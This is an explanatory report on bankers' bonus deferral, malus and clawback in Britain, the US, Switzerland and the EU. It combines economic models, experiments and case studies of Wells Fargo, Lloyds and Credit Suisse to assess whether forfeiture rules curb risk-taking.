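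The competitiveness argument for a shorter deferral period is that Britain's seven years was longer than most countries required and made senior people reluctant to take jobs there. Banks told the PRA that it hampered recruitment from abroad and from other industries such as technology. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made a similar complaint in a 2024 speech, calling the UK "an international outlier on deferral arrangements". Banks can also lose staff to hedge funds and technology companies that do not defer pay in this way, and a shorter period reduces that disadvantage but does not remove it.

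The PRA also argued that shorter deferral could leave more pay at risk by making bonuses attractive again. It cited Bank of England research suggesting that long deferral had led banks to pay more in total and to move pay into fixed salary, which they cannot cancel or reclaim and which is harder to cut when profits fall. But to keep £3m open to malus under the new rules, the bank in the example would have to more than double the yearly bonus, from £1m to about £2.2m.

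The argument against shortening deferral is that 30 per cent of bad outcomes surface after four years, including some well-known scandals in which responsibility took many years to establish. The regulators accept that more failures may emerge after the last instalment has vested, but reply that banks can freeze vesting, cut unvested pay from other years and use clawback. The first two remedies depend on the employee having unvested pay, which the reform reduces, so banks now rely mainly on clawback for failures that emerge slowly. For senior managers of large banks, British deferral is also now a year shorter than the EU's, so the change did more than bring Britain into line with its nearest competitors.

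### Wrong accounts in the United States

US clawback law mainly covers companies that publish wrong accounts. Under the two main federal provisions, a bank that loses billions on reckless loans does not have to reclaim any pay if it reported the loans correctly.

The older provision is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. It applies when a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus, other incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, along with any profits they made from selling its shares in that period. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2016, in *SEC v. Jensen*, that they must repay even if the misconduct was not their own. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),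 which regulates US securities markets, can enforce the section, so shareholders cannot sue under it.

The newer provision applies even without misconduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, required the SEC to make listed companies adopt clawback policies. The SEC adopted Rule 10D-1 in 2022, and companies had to have policies in place by December 2023. When a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover the excess incentive pay that its current and former executive officers received in the previous three financial years. The rule covers companies in every industry that are listed on US stock exchanges. It has few exceptions, such as when recovery would cost more than it brought in.

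Suppose an executive's bonus is 0.2 per cent of profit, and the company reports a profit of $500m and pays $1m. If the accounts contained an honest mistake and the true profit was $400m, the bonus should have been $800,000 and the executive must return $200,000. The executive owes the full $200,000 even if they had nothing to do with the accounts and have already paid tax on the money. Repayment leaves them roughly where correct accounts would have left them, with no added penalty. The rule covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, including the share price, so it excludes salary, fully discretionary bonuses and shares that vest simply with time.

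The same event can therefore cost a British banker a bonus and an American one nothing, or the reverse.

| What happened | British malus | British clawback | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans fail in a recession, nobody is at fault, the accounts are correct | Yes, if the downturn is material | No | No | No |
| The bank ignores its own risk limits, the accounts are correct | Yes, if the failure is material | Yes, depending on responsibility | No | No |
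| An honest accounting mistake inflates profit and a bonus based on it | Only if it counts as a material error or risk failure | Only if it counts as a material error or risk failure | No | Yes, the excess |
| A subordinate falsifies the accounts without the chief executive's knowledge | Possible, if the chief executive was responsible for the failing | Possible, on the same basis | Yes, from the chief executive and chief financial officer | Yes, the excess |

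Companies have complained about Rule 10D-1, and the SEC under its chair Paul Atkins is loosening pay regulation generally. Its main proposal so far, from May 2026, would exempt about 81 per cent of listed companies from much of their pay disclosure and from shareholder votes on pay. None of the changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* (2026) affects the clawback rule. Another law firm's report, Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026), says the SEC sent a further pay-disclosure proposal for White House review in August 2026. The SEC could narrow the clawback rule, but only Congress can repeal the section of Dodd-Frank that requires one.

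### The unfinished American rule on bankers' pay

For financial institutions with at least $1bn of assets, Section 956 of Dodd-Frank also orders six agencies to jointly ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a material financial loss. The law gave the agencies nine months to do so, as bankregblog recounts in *The Third Attempt at Section 956*.

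American regulators proposed a rule in 2011 and later replaced it with a more detailed proposal. The SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) would have required the largest institutions to defer 60 per cent of their senior executives' yearly incentive pay for at least four years. They would also have needed the power to claw pay back for seven years after it vested if the person had committed fraud or caused the institution significant harm through misconduct. The deferral terms would have been close to what Britain requires now, but the clawback trigger would have been narrower, since it did not cover failures of risk management without misconduct.

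In May 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in an official notice that it and two other agencies had adopted the proposal again (OCC, 2024). A fourth agency followed, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve did not. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had agreed to formal publication only if all six approved, so the proposal never appeared in the official register of US rules, as Reed (2025) explained to the FDIC's board in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*. The board withdrew its permission to publish in March 2025. That September the SEC moved section 956 to the list of long-term projects on its regulatory agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on a website for pay specialists. The deadline passed in 2011 and there is still no final rule.

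In 2010, US banking regulators issued guidance that named deferral as one of several ways to make pay reflect risk, but it set no minimum. Another section of Dodd-Frank lets the FDIC recover two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for a financial company's failure. This power applies only when the government winds up the company under a special procedure for failures that threaten the whole financial system. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the FDIC used the ordinary procedure for failed banks, so the power did not apply.

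## What deferral and forfeiture do to risk-taking

Regulators require banks to defer bonuses because they expect bankers to take more care when a later failure can cost them money. In laboratory experiments, people have chosen safer investments under this threat. The evidence from real banks is much weaker, mainly because governments raised capital requirements and tightened supervision in the same years as they changed the pay rules. Economic theory suggests that moderate deferral can make a bank safer but very long deferral can make it riskier.

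### How a delay changes the value of a bonus

A bank might promise a manager a fixed bonus, payable only if the bank has not failed by a certain date. According to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), moving the date back has two opposite effects on the manager's incentive to be careful. Careful and careless managers often produce similar results at first, so survival over a longer period is better evidence of care. But the manager values a later bonus less, because people prefer money sooner and because the bank could fail through bad luck before the date.

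Suppose the manager discounts future pay at 15 per cent a year, the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, and every year of survival adds the same amount of evidence about the manager's care. The strength of the incentive is then proportional to

T × e^(−0.20T),

where T is the number of years until payment. Moving the payment from year one to year three doubles the incentive. It peaks at year five, and at year ten it is weaker than at year three. For a manager who discounts at 35 per cent, the peak comes after two and a half years.

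### How shareholders respond to a deferral rule

This calculation holds the bonus fixed, but a bank that must defer pay can also change the size of the bonus or the salary. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore model the shareholders' choice of contract. Their shareholders want too little care, because lenders expect a government rescue and so lend to the bank cheaply whatever its risks. They cannot observe the manager's care, only whether the bank is still standing, and the manager is more impatient than they are. To obtain a level of care a, the contract must satisfy

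B × I(T) = c′(a),

where B is what the bonus is worth to the manager today, I(T) is how strongly survival until year T depends on the manager's care, and c′(a) is the personal cost to the manager of taking slightly more care. Shareholders can obtain more care by offering a larger bonus or by paying it later.

A minimum deferral period, like a tax, makes it more expensive for shareholders to get some levels of care from a manager. It makes the bank safer if it raises the cost of low care by more than the cost of high care. Whether it does depends largely on what the manager could earn elsewhere.

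If competition for managers is strong, the bank pays just enough to keep its manager. The market then sets B, and the bank can get more care only by paying later. Suppose shareholders would pay after two years to get low care, after three to get moderate care and after four to get high care, and that they choose low care when there is no rule. A three-year minimum makes low care more expensive but doesn't change the cost of moderate care, so shareholders have a reason to switch to moderate care.

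If the manager earns more than any rival would pay, shareholders can encourage care with a larger bonus instead of a later one. The effect of a small extension of the deferral period then depends on when evidence about the manager's care arrives. In the cases Hoffmann and colleagues work through, an extension increases care if the most telling evidence comes late, reduces it if that evidence comes early, and has no effect if evidence arrives at a steady rate.

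Strict deferral reduces care in either situation, because more care requires a larger bonus and deferral makes large bonuses expensive. Suppose the manager's discount rate is ten percentage points above the shareholders'. A bonus worth £100,000 to the manager today costs shareholders about £135,000 if they pay it after three years, so £35,000 is wasted. If they wait ten years and evidence arrives steadily, a bonus worth £30,000 to the manager today gives the same incentive, but it costs them about £82,000, so £52,000 is wasted. Doubling the incentive doubles the waste. Shareholders therefore weaken the incentive and, where they must, make up the manager's pay with salary. As the minimum period grows without limit, care falls to zero. The theory does not establish how many years count as strict.

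In the model, a rule requiring malus adds nothing, because shareholders who have to defer a bonus already choose to cancel it if the bank fails. Real shareholders may not do this without a rule. Forfeiture would add something if it also covered salary, because paying through salary is the main way to avoid it. Martin Wheatley, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, was among the regulators who considered extending it to salary.

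Hoffmann and colleagues also find that deferral alone can produce the best achievable level of care only if capital requirements are high enough. Capital rules reduce shareholders' desire to take risks with other people's money, whereas a deferral rule only makes it more expensive to act on that desire.

The argument about outside options is relevant to Britain's decision to shorten deferral, which regulators justified partly by the competition for staff. In the model, moderate deferral most reliably increases care when banks face strong competition from unregulated employers, such as hedge funds. Competition among banks has a less certain effect, because a rule that binds every bank also makes a rival bank's offer less attractive.

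### A simulation in which deferral changed nothing

*Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, 2016) takes contracts as given and simulates the effect of new rules on 85 US banks, using chief executives' pay from 2004 to 2006. In the simulation, each chief executive receives a share of any profit but pays nothing towards a loss, and so gains from more volatile earnings.

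Suppose a bank makes or loses £10m each year with equal probability, and its chief executive receives 1 per cent of any profit. With yearly bonuses, the expected bonus over two years is £100,000. If the bank instead pays the bonus on the two years' combined profit, the executive gets £200,000 with a probability of one quarter and otherwise nothing, so the expected bonus is £50,000. Setting losses against profits halves the reward for volatility, but an executive who doubled the possible gains and losses would still double the expected bonus.

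The simulation treats deferral as this kind of longer accounting period, of two or five years. It also assumes that chief executives face a penalty for changing their bank's risk in either direction, and sets the penalty so that each bank's risk at the end of 2006 was the level its chief executive preferred. Under these assumptions, deferral had no effect on risk. Capping bonuses at the level of salary reduced the volatility of earnings by 13 per cent on average, but had almost no effect at the ten riskiest banks.

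The simulation's result for deferral follows from its assumptions, regardless of the bank data. An executive who still gains from volatility under deferral, and bears a cost to reduce it, will never reduce it. When Jokivuolle and colleagues let that cost be negative, as it would be if executives had other reasons to want a safer bank, deferral did lower risk. The simulation is also a poor test of malus, because its deferred bonuses can't be cancelled for misconduct or for a failure that emerges later.

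The two models also differ on the effect of bonus caps. Hoffmann and colleagues expect a cap to make banks less safe because bonuses in their model reward care, whereas those in the simulation reward volatility. Real bonuses probably reward both.

### Laboratory tests of malus

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics, tested forfeiture in an experiment in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* Participants first invested an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then invested for an imaginary bank and could earn a small cash bonus. According to *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?*, a summary by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, the participants were 392 master's students.

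The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three bonus schemes. One group received a bonus proportional to any positive return, and a second received the same bonus up to a cap. The third lost the bonus if the investment failed in the following period, which imitates malus.

Participants with the proportional bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Those with the cap or malus chose high-risk investments less often than the proportional group did. But when bonuses required returns above a high target, all three groups took more risk and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

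To see why a target can undo malus, suppose a safe investment succeeds 95 per cent of the time in each period and earns a £10 bonus, while a risky one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns £13.

| Bonus scheme | Expected bonus, safe investment | Expected bonus, risky investment |
|---|---|---|
| Paid after one successful period | £9.50 | £10.40 |
| Paid only after two successful periods (malus) | £9.03 | £8.32 |
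| Malus, with a target that only the risky investment can reach | £0 | £8.32 |

Malus makes the safe investment more attractive, but a demanding target leaves the risky one as the only way to earn anything. A bank could therefore comply with the deferral rules and still encourage its staff to take risks by setting demanding targets.

Harris, Tanaka and Soane found a similar effect in a second experiment, with 253 participants. The cap and malus reduced risk-taking when bonuses depended on a participant's own results, but had a significantly weaker effect when bonuses depended on beating other people. Participants took less risk when they received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

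Malus did not appear to make people work less. In the first experiment, participants could do sums to reveal more investments to choose from. About 7 per cent of the malus group attempted no sums, compared with 9 per cent of the proportional group and nearly 20 per cent of the capped group.

Because participants were randomly assigned, other regulations can't explain these results, as they might in data from real banks. The participants were students playing for small sums, though, and the failure that triggered malus happened within the game, so nobody waited years for the money. The experiments are good evidence that the threat of forfeiture can change a choice, but they don't show how much it would change a banker's choice when the forfeiture could come several years later.

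*The effect of bonus deferral on managers' self-interest* reports an experiment that asked participants whether they would make an investment that helped their company in the long run but reduced their own bonus. They were more willing to do so if the company would pay the bonus later, even with no threat of losing it. Participants with deferred bonuses apparently gave more weight to the company's future and to their own reputation, but this held only for those who expected to leave their business unit soon. The participants responded to a written scenario, and an imaginary bonus is easier to give up than a real one.

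### British banks after 2010

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the British Remuneration Code of 2010, which made banks defer a large part of bonuses. They compared British banks with other British companies and, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?*, also used data on EU and US banks of similar size. They measured systemic risk, the danger that one company's troubles spread through the financial system. It rose after 2010 for both banks and other companies, but less for the banks, so the code may have restrained the increase.

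The main threat to this conclusion is that the code was one of many changes affecting banks. In the same year, international regulators agreed on Basel III, which raised banks' capital requirements, and extra capital makes a bank safer however its staff behave. Comparing banks with other companies controls for shocks to the whole British economy, and comparing them with foreign banks controls for some international shocks. Neither comparison controls for changes that affected only British banks. Yerramilli (2025), in a presentation at a conference of the US deposit insurer, also pointed to "confounding effects" around the code.

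An earlier version of the study, Kleymenova and Tuna's *Regulation of compensation and systemic risk*, found that the stock market initially reacted positively to the code. This fits poorly with the theory that shareholders themselves want risky pay, since a binding deferral rule always costs shareholders money in Hoffmann and colleagues' main model. It fits better with the view that boards were paying executives in ways that hurt shareholders, in which case shareholders should welcome the rule.

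The 2021 study also found that, after the code, chief executives left British banks voluntarily more often than they left other British companies. The pay rules are one possible reason, but running a British bank had also become a harder and less popular job.

### What longer deferral does to pay

A later change in the British rules gives a cleaner comparison because it affected only some of the senior staff in the same banks. In 2016 the minimum deferral period rose from three years to five or seven for some material risk takers and stayed at three for the rest. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, followed 778 material risk takers at five large banks from 2014 to 2017. They studied pay but did not measure risk-taking.

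Total pay grew by an average of 8.9 per cent in 2016 for the 298 people with longer deferral and by 6.8 per cent for the others. The share of bonus that banks deferred beyond the legal minimum fell from 4.7 to 2.2 per cent for the 298 and from 4.5 to 3.5 per cent for the others.

Part of the pay difference may be due to the Senior Managers Regime, which Britain introduced in the same year. It made named individuals accountable for specific parts of a bank, and the same people faced seven-year deferral. Some of the affected staff may also have been promoted. The statistical tests differ on which group gained. When Sakalauskaite and Harris compared pay before and after the change, the extra increase was significant for the five-year group but not the seven-year group. When they compared growth in 2016 with growth in the years on either side, it was significant for the seven-year group but not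 the five-year group.

Banks might pay more because employees value money less when they have to wait for it. The table shows how much value a deferred bonus loses at three discount rates when it vests in equal yearly instalments.

| Instalments vest in | 4% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 7% | 17% | 30% |
| Years 1 to 4 | 9% | 21% | 35% |
| Years 1 to 5 | 11% | 24% | 40% |
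| Years 3 to 7 | 18% | 37% | 58% |

The last row is the old British schedule for senior managers, and the second is the current minimum. A patient employee would lose little by waiting under either schedule, but one who discounts at 20 per cent would value pay deferred under the old schedule at less than half its face value.

The 2016 pay rises give a rough idea of the discount rate. Pay grew 1.5 percentage points faster for staff who moved to five years' deferral than for those who stayed at three. Bonuses were about half of their pay, and banks deferred about half of each bonus. A discount rate of 4 per cent would justify a rise of only about 0.9 per cent of total pay, and justifying the whole difference would require a rate of about 8 per cent. Sakalauskaite and Harris, who assumed 4 per cent, also found that the delay in payment did not fully explain the rises. Employees may also have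 wanted compensation for the greater risk of losing the money.

If banks raise pay to make up for deferral, the rule costs them money but can still work, because the employee still has a deferred bonus to lose. A rise in salary is more worrying. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a salary increase after regulators lengthen deferral is a sign that the deferral period is already too long. Fixed pay grew by 10.9 per cent for the affected British staff, compared with 8.9 per cent for others. But their bonuses did not shrink relative to fixed pay any more than other people's did, so there is only weak evidence that Britain's deferral period was too long.

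### Clawback at US companies

Most research on clawbacks covers US companies, where the usual trigger is a correction to the accounts. It therefore mainly tests whether executives report more honestly or interpret accounting rules less aggressively, not whether their companies take less risk.

Clawbacks may also have side effects. *The effect of bonus deferral on managers' self-interest* cites US research, including DeHaan and colleagues (2013) and Hodge and Winn (2012), suggesting that clawbacks lead chief executives to demand higher pay and executives to make riskier reporting choices. An executive who could lose a bonus if the company corrects its accounts has a reason to avoid errors, but also to resist admitting them.

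A board that adopts a clawback policy before the law requires it may be hiring better auditors or replacing a weak finance director at the same time. Comparing adopters with other companies can therefore overstate the effect of clawbacks, because some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

Ruigrok and Lin (2023), in *Regulating Executive Remuneration at Swiss Global Systemically Important Banks*, reviewed this research for the Swiss government after the collapse of Credit Suisse. They concluded that deferral combined with closer monitoring reduces misconduct and tends to attract more productive people, though the combination makes it hard to tell how much deferral contributes. They also warned that legal, accounting and social barriers make clawback hard to enforce, so it is less of a threat to executives who know this. They recommended that Switzerland lengthen deferral and adopt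 clawback for bank executives without overstating its benefits.

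## How often banks reduce or reclaim bonuses

The threat of losing pay can restrain bankers only if they think their employer might carry it out. Banks in most large economies now write malus into their contracts, and many include clawback, but they use malus sparingly and clawback hardly at all. After a failure, they more often make an in-year adjustment, reducing the current year's bonus before awarding it. The employee has no firm claim to that money yet, so has little to contest in court.

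### What supervisors counted

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2017) made the broadest international count, asking supervisors in 24 jurisdictions how often firms had used each power to reduce or reclaim bonuses between 2013 and 2015. The count includes failed attempts.

| Supervisors' answers for 2013–15 | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| No cases, although the law allowed it | 9 | 14 |
| A limited number of cases | 13 | 4 |
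| More frequent use | 2 | 0 |
| Law forbade it or made it doubtful | 0 | 5 |
| No clear answer | 0 | 1 |

Malus was more frequent in Britain and the United States than in the other jurisdictions. Only Italy, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States reported any clawback. Britain reported none, partly because its rules required clawback only for bonuses awarded from 2015 onwards.

These figures count countries rather than bankers or money, so a country where banks cancelled one award and a country where they cancelled forty could both fall in the second row. In 2021 the FSB described in-year adjustments and malus as common, while legal and practical obstacles still kept clawback from spreading. In 2024 it reported that clawback was still hard to enforce and often led to long legal battles, especially in the United States and Europe. The description of in-year adjustments and malus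 as common is hard to interpret without knowing how many failures gave banks grounds to act.

Under the rules that accompany Rule 10D-1, a listed American company must now mark on the cover of its annual report whether the accounts correct an earlier error, and whether it had to work out if executives owed money back. It must also disclose any sum it is due to recover. Counting corrected accounts would overstate the number of recoveries, because a marked box does not mean that anyone repaid anything. If a company misstated its debts but not its profit, for example, and its bonuses depended only on profit, its executives owe nothing.

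### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff demanding targets for selling extra accounts and cards to customers. Many met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. On 8 September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185m to the city and two federal regulators. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the sales practices, and a review had found about two million accounts that staff might have opened without permission.

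Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, announced in July 2016 that she would retire at the end of the year. The chief executive, John Stumpf, called her "a standard-bearer of our culture". Because she was retiring, she stood to keep her share awards and options.

The board made the first forfeitures on 27 September 2016, a week after senators questioned Stumpf at a hearing. It cancelled about $41m of Stumpf's unvested shares and about $19m of Tolstedt's, and neither received a bonus for 2016. Stumpf resigned two weeks later.

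Wells Fargo's independent directors published their investigation in April 2017, blaming the sales targets and a structure that left the branch network largely to police itself. They found that Tolstedt had resisted scrutiny and played down the problem to the board, and that Stumpf had been too slow to act. The board then treated Tolstedt's departure as a dismissal for cause, which cancelled options worth about $47m. It also reclaimed about $28m that the bank had paid Stumpf in March 2016 under a 2013 share award.

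| Pay lost, in $m | Stumpf | Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares cancelled, September 2016 | 41 | 19 |
| Unexercised options cancelled, April 2017 | 0 | 47 |
| Pay already received and reclaimed, April 2017 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 66 |

The bank had already paid out only about a fifth of the $135m. Tolstedt's options were an intermediate case, because she could have exercised them but had not, and the bank could cancel them without asking her for anything. The board put the total pay lost by all the executives involved at more than $180m, including about $32m from eight other senior executives, who lost their 2016 bonuses and part of their share awards.

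Regulators' penalties came years later and went to the government, not the bank. In January 2020 Stumpf agreed to pay the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency $17.5m and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt agreed to a $17m penalty and a ban in March 2023. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The bank paid $3bn in February 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

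The board deserves some credit for cancelling far more pay than most boards ever have, but it acted nearly three years after the first newspaper investigation and less than three weeks after the public settlement. One case can't show what it would have done without the fines and the hearing. Still, the timing suggests that outside pressure mattered more than the contracts, which had contained forfeiture terms all along.

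### Lloyds

Payment protection insurance was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. British banks sold it to millions of customers, many of whom did not want it or could never have claimed on it. In 2011 Lloyds Banking Group set aside £3.2bn to compensate its customers, and the bill eventually passed £20bn.

In February 2012 Lloyds cut the 2010 bonuses of 13 current and former directors and senior executives by about £1.5m in total. Eric Daniels, the former chief executive, lost about £580,000, or 40 per cent of his £1.45m award. The other twelve lost smaller percentages of theirs. Lloyds had deferred these awards in shares and had not yet released them, so the cuts were malus and Daniels did not have to repay any money. Newspapers reported the cuts as clawbacks.

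Lloyds had stopped selling the insurance in 2010, so the awards it cut were mostly for work done after the worst of the selling. Bonuses from earlier years had already been paid. When a problem emerges slowly, a bank can apply malus only to the pay it still holds, which may have little to do with the decision at fault. The £1.5m was also small compared with the harm, at less than 0.05% of what Lloyds had set aside for customers by then.

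Lloyds later mishandled customers' complaints about the same insurance, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £117m in June 2015. The bank had reduced its 2014 bonus pool by £30m in response. This in-year adjustment was twenty times the size of the 2012 malus but was spread over many more people.

### Credit Suisse and the power to cancel promised pay

When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss state gave it liquidity aid and arranged its takeover by its rival UBS. On 23 May 2023 the finance ministry ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all bonuses it had promised its executive board but not yet paid. The ministry also ordered cuts of 50 per cent for managers one level down and 25 per cent for those two levels down. The order affected about 1,000 people, and the government put the value of the lost bonuses at about 62m Swiss francs, according to a news report on bbc.bm.

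Twelve Credit Suisse managers, none from the executive board, jointly challenged the ministry's order cancelling their bonuses and won in March 2025. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025), the bonuses were guaranteed contractual claims, which the constitution protects as property, so the state could take them only under a clear statute. Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act allows measures on pay while a bank receives state aid, and the court read this as permitting only a temporary freeze. The ministry had cancelled the pay permanently, although the aid had ended by August 2023.

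The ministry and UBS had also argued that these managers shared responsibility for the bank's strategy and failure. The judges replied that fault was not the legal issue, because the law did not make it a condition. They added that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks or endangered the bank through wrongdoing.

The Federal Department of Finance and UBS both appealed. In July 2025 the Federal Supreme Court suspended the lower court's 2025 ruling (bluewin, *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers*), so UBS did not have to pay while the court considered the appeals. On 15 October 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the ruling and upheld the cuts.

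The judges instead read the sentence's reference to the period of state aid as a limit on when the government may act, not on how long its measures last. Blick's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse* (2026) gives the rest of their reasoning. The statute says the right to variable pay can be "limited", which goes further than postponing it, and the government had told parliament when it proposed the law that measures could extend to cancelling bonuses. The judges also rejected the managers' claim that the cuts were a punishment, holding that the law serves to prevent misuse of public money and that the managers' pay plans had warned them of possible reductions. The bank's later repayment of the aid made no difference, according to La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026).

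Michael Heim, a Swiss financial journalist, welcomed the decision in Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). He pointed out that the order would have had no practical effect under the lower court's reading.

The judgment makes it easier for Switzerland to cut pay after a rescue, because the state does not have to prove who caused the failure. But a second-tier manager who had argued against the bank's riskiest business lost the same 50 per cent as one who had promoted it. A rule like this gives managers a shared reason to keep the bank out of trouble, but little personal reward for objecting to a particular deal. The cuts were also modest, averaging 68,000 francs, or about 5 per cent of the 1.4m francs in cash that those affected had earned on average in their last year.

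Settling whether it was legal to withhold money that the managers had never received took almost three and a half years. In a clawback case, the managers would have had the money throughout the dispute. The ruling does not cover clawbacks or cuts that a bank makes on its own initiative.

### Why banks seldom use these powers

It is hard to prove that one manager is responsible for a loss, because committees approve large loans, superiors set the targets, and the people who wrote a risky strategy may have left before it fails. A bank that singles out one manager has to explain why the others keep their pay, and the manager's lawyers can ask for emails that show who else knew. The finance ministry and UBS could not connect any of the twelve Credit Suisse managers to the bank's collapse.

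Employment law protects paid wages more strongly than promised ones. The FSB noted in 2017 that Argentine law treats pay as employees' property once they receive it, and that Mexican law forbids employers to fine their staff for any reason. Seven other jurisdictions, including France, Spain and Switzerland, expected legal obstacles to clawback beyond an ordinary appeal. Only Japan and Turkey reported comparable obstacles to malus. Guerdon Associates' *FSB Workshop* describes France and Germany as moving towards changing their laws, though firms at the meeting still hesitated to use clawback.

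Repaying a bonus in full can cost more than the recipient kept after tax. Suppose the lending director from the earlier example has received £90,000 of a £100,000 bonus and kept £49,500 after paying 45 per cent income tax. If the bank demands the full £90,000, the director must find £40,500 from other savings and then try to recover the tax from the government. If the bank asks only for what the director kept, it gives up almost half of its claim. Malus avoids the problem because the unvested money has not yet been taxed.

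Boards also have reasons not to reclaim bonuses from former colleagues. The directors often approved the strategy and set the bonus targets. A lawsuit could reveal what they knew, help customers who are suing the bank, and cost more than it recovers. Directors may also worry about recruitment. The FSB acknowledged in 2024 that powers to reclaim pay can make it harder for financial firms to attract and keep talented people.

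Many cases end when the executive leaves. The bank wants a quick departure and a promise not to sue, the executive wants to keep the unvested shares, and they can agree to this before anyone has investigated. Tolstedt's case nearly ended this way. The board could cancel her options only because it later reclassified her retirement as a dismissal.

### The expected cost of a bad decision

A simple formula shows how these obstacles weaken malus. The forfeiture that an employee should expect from a bad decision is

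F = p × q × U,

where p is the chance that the failure comes to light before the last instalment vests, q is the chance that the employer then acts, and U is the average amount still unvested at that point.

The bank defers £40,000 of the lending director's £100,000 bonus and pays it in four equal yearly instalments. If the loans are certain to fail, the chance that the failure surfaces might be 10 per cent in the first year, 15 per cent in the second, 20 per cent in the third and 25 per cent in the fourth. These invented yearly figures add up to 70 per cent, the share of bad outcomes that British regulators found within four years.

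| Year in which the failure surfaces | Chance | Still unvested | Chance × unvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | £40,000 | £4,000 |
| 2 | 15% | £30,000 | £4,500 |
| 3 | 20% | £20,000 | £4,000 |
| 4 | 25% | £10,000 | £2,500 |
| Total | 70% | | £15,000 |

The £15,000 is p × U, with U at about £21,400. If the bank cancels all the unvested pay in one case out of five, the expected forfeiture is

F = 0.7 × 0.2 × £21,400 ≈ £3,000.

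So a director who knows that the loans will fail expects to lose 3 per cent of the bonus. If approving the loans adds more than £3,000 to the bonus, the director still gains by approving them. Even if the bank always acted, the expected loss would be only £15,000. A director who thinks the loans have a one-in-ten chance of failing would expect to lose a tenth of these amounts.

Clawback covers much more money than malus. Suppose the failure has a further 5 per cent chance of surfacing in each of years five, six and seven. By the same method, the expected amount already paid when the failure surfaces is £70,000, nearly five times the malus figure. If the bank recovers that money in only one case in fifty, clawback adds £1,400 to the expected loss. At one case in ten, it would add £7,000, more than twice what malus contributes.

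The expected loss is also larger for a director who earns the same bonus every year, if the bank is willing to cut awards from other years. Just after each award, the director has £100,000 unvested. If the bank cut all of it in one case out of five, the expected loss over the first four years would be 0.7 × 0.2 × £100,000, or £14,000. A director who has resigned or stopped earning bonuses has less unvested pay to lose each year.

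### Whether an unused threat can work

Defenders can reply that these powers may have a strong effect even if banks rarely use them. If staff take care because they might lose their bonuses, banks will have few reasons to cancel any. In the laboratory experiments, malus made students choose safer investments before anyone had lost a bonus.

Deterrence can't fully explain why banks used malus so rarely, because they had plenty of occasions to use it. In November 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority fined five large banks a total of £1.1bn for failing to control their currency traders. Most supervisors surveyed by the FSB reported few or no uses of malus in the three-year period that included those fines.

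The effect of an unused threat also depends on what people believe about q. Bankers who watch colleagues leave with their awards intact will lower their estimate. A single well-known case can raise it, and asset managers told the FSB that disciplining one person sends a message to a large part of the staff. If the lending director came to think that the bank would act in half of all cases instead of a fifth, the director's expected loss from malus would rise from £3,000 to £7,500, even if the bank cancelled no more awards than before.

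The powers may also influence negotiations that supervisors don't count. An executive who knows that the bank could cancel every unvested share may agree to give up half of them to leave quietly, and the bank may record this as a settlement. Official figures could then miss some of the pay that people lose because malus exists, as well as cases in which the bank accepted half when it had good grounds to take everything.

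## The bonus cap in the European Union and its repeal in Britain

Malus and clawback work only if a bank is willing to take money away from its staff, and most banks rarely are. A bonus cap avoids this problem by limiting the bonus before the bank awards it. The European Union has capped the bonuses of material risk takers since 2014. Britain opposed the cap but applied it for almost ten years, then abolished it in October 2023.

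### A limit on a ratio

Article 94 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive limits a material risk taker's variable pay to the amount of their fixed pay. Shareholders can vote to raise the limit to twice fixed pay. According to *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2019), only 3 per cent of EU banks obtained such a vote, but those banks held more than half of the sector's assets.

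The cap limits the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, not total pay. A bank can pay a trader €6m if at least €3m of it is fixed, or at least €2m if shareholders approve. Under the one-to-one limit, a bank must pay a euro of fixed pay, whatever the results, for every euro of bonus it wants to offer.

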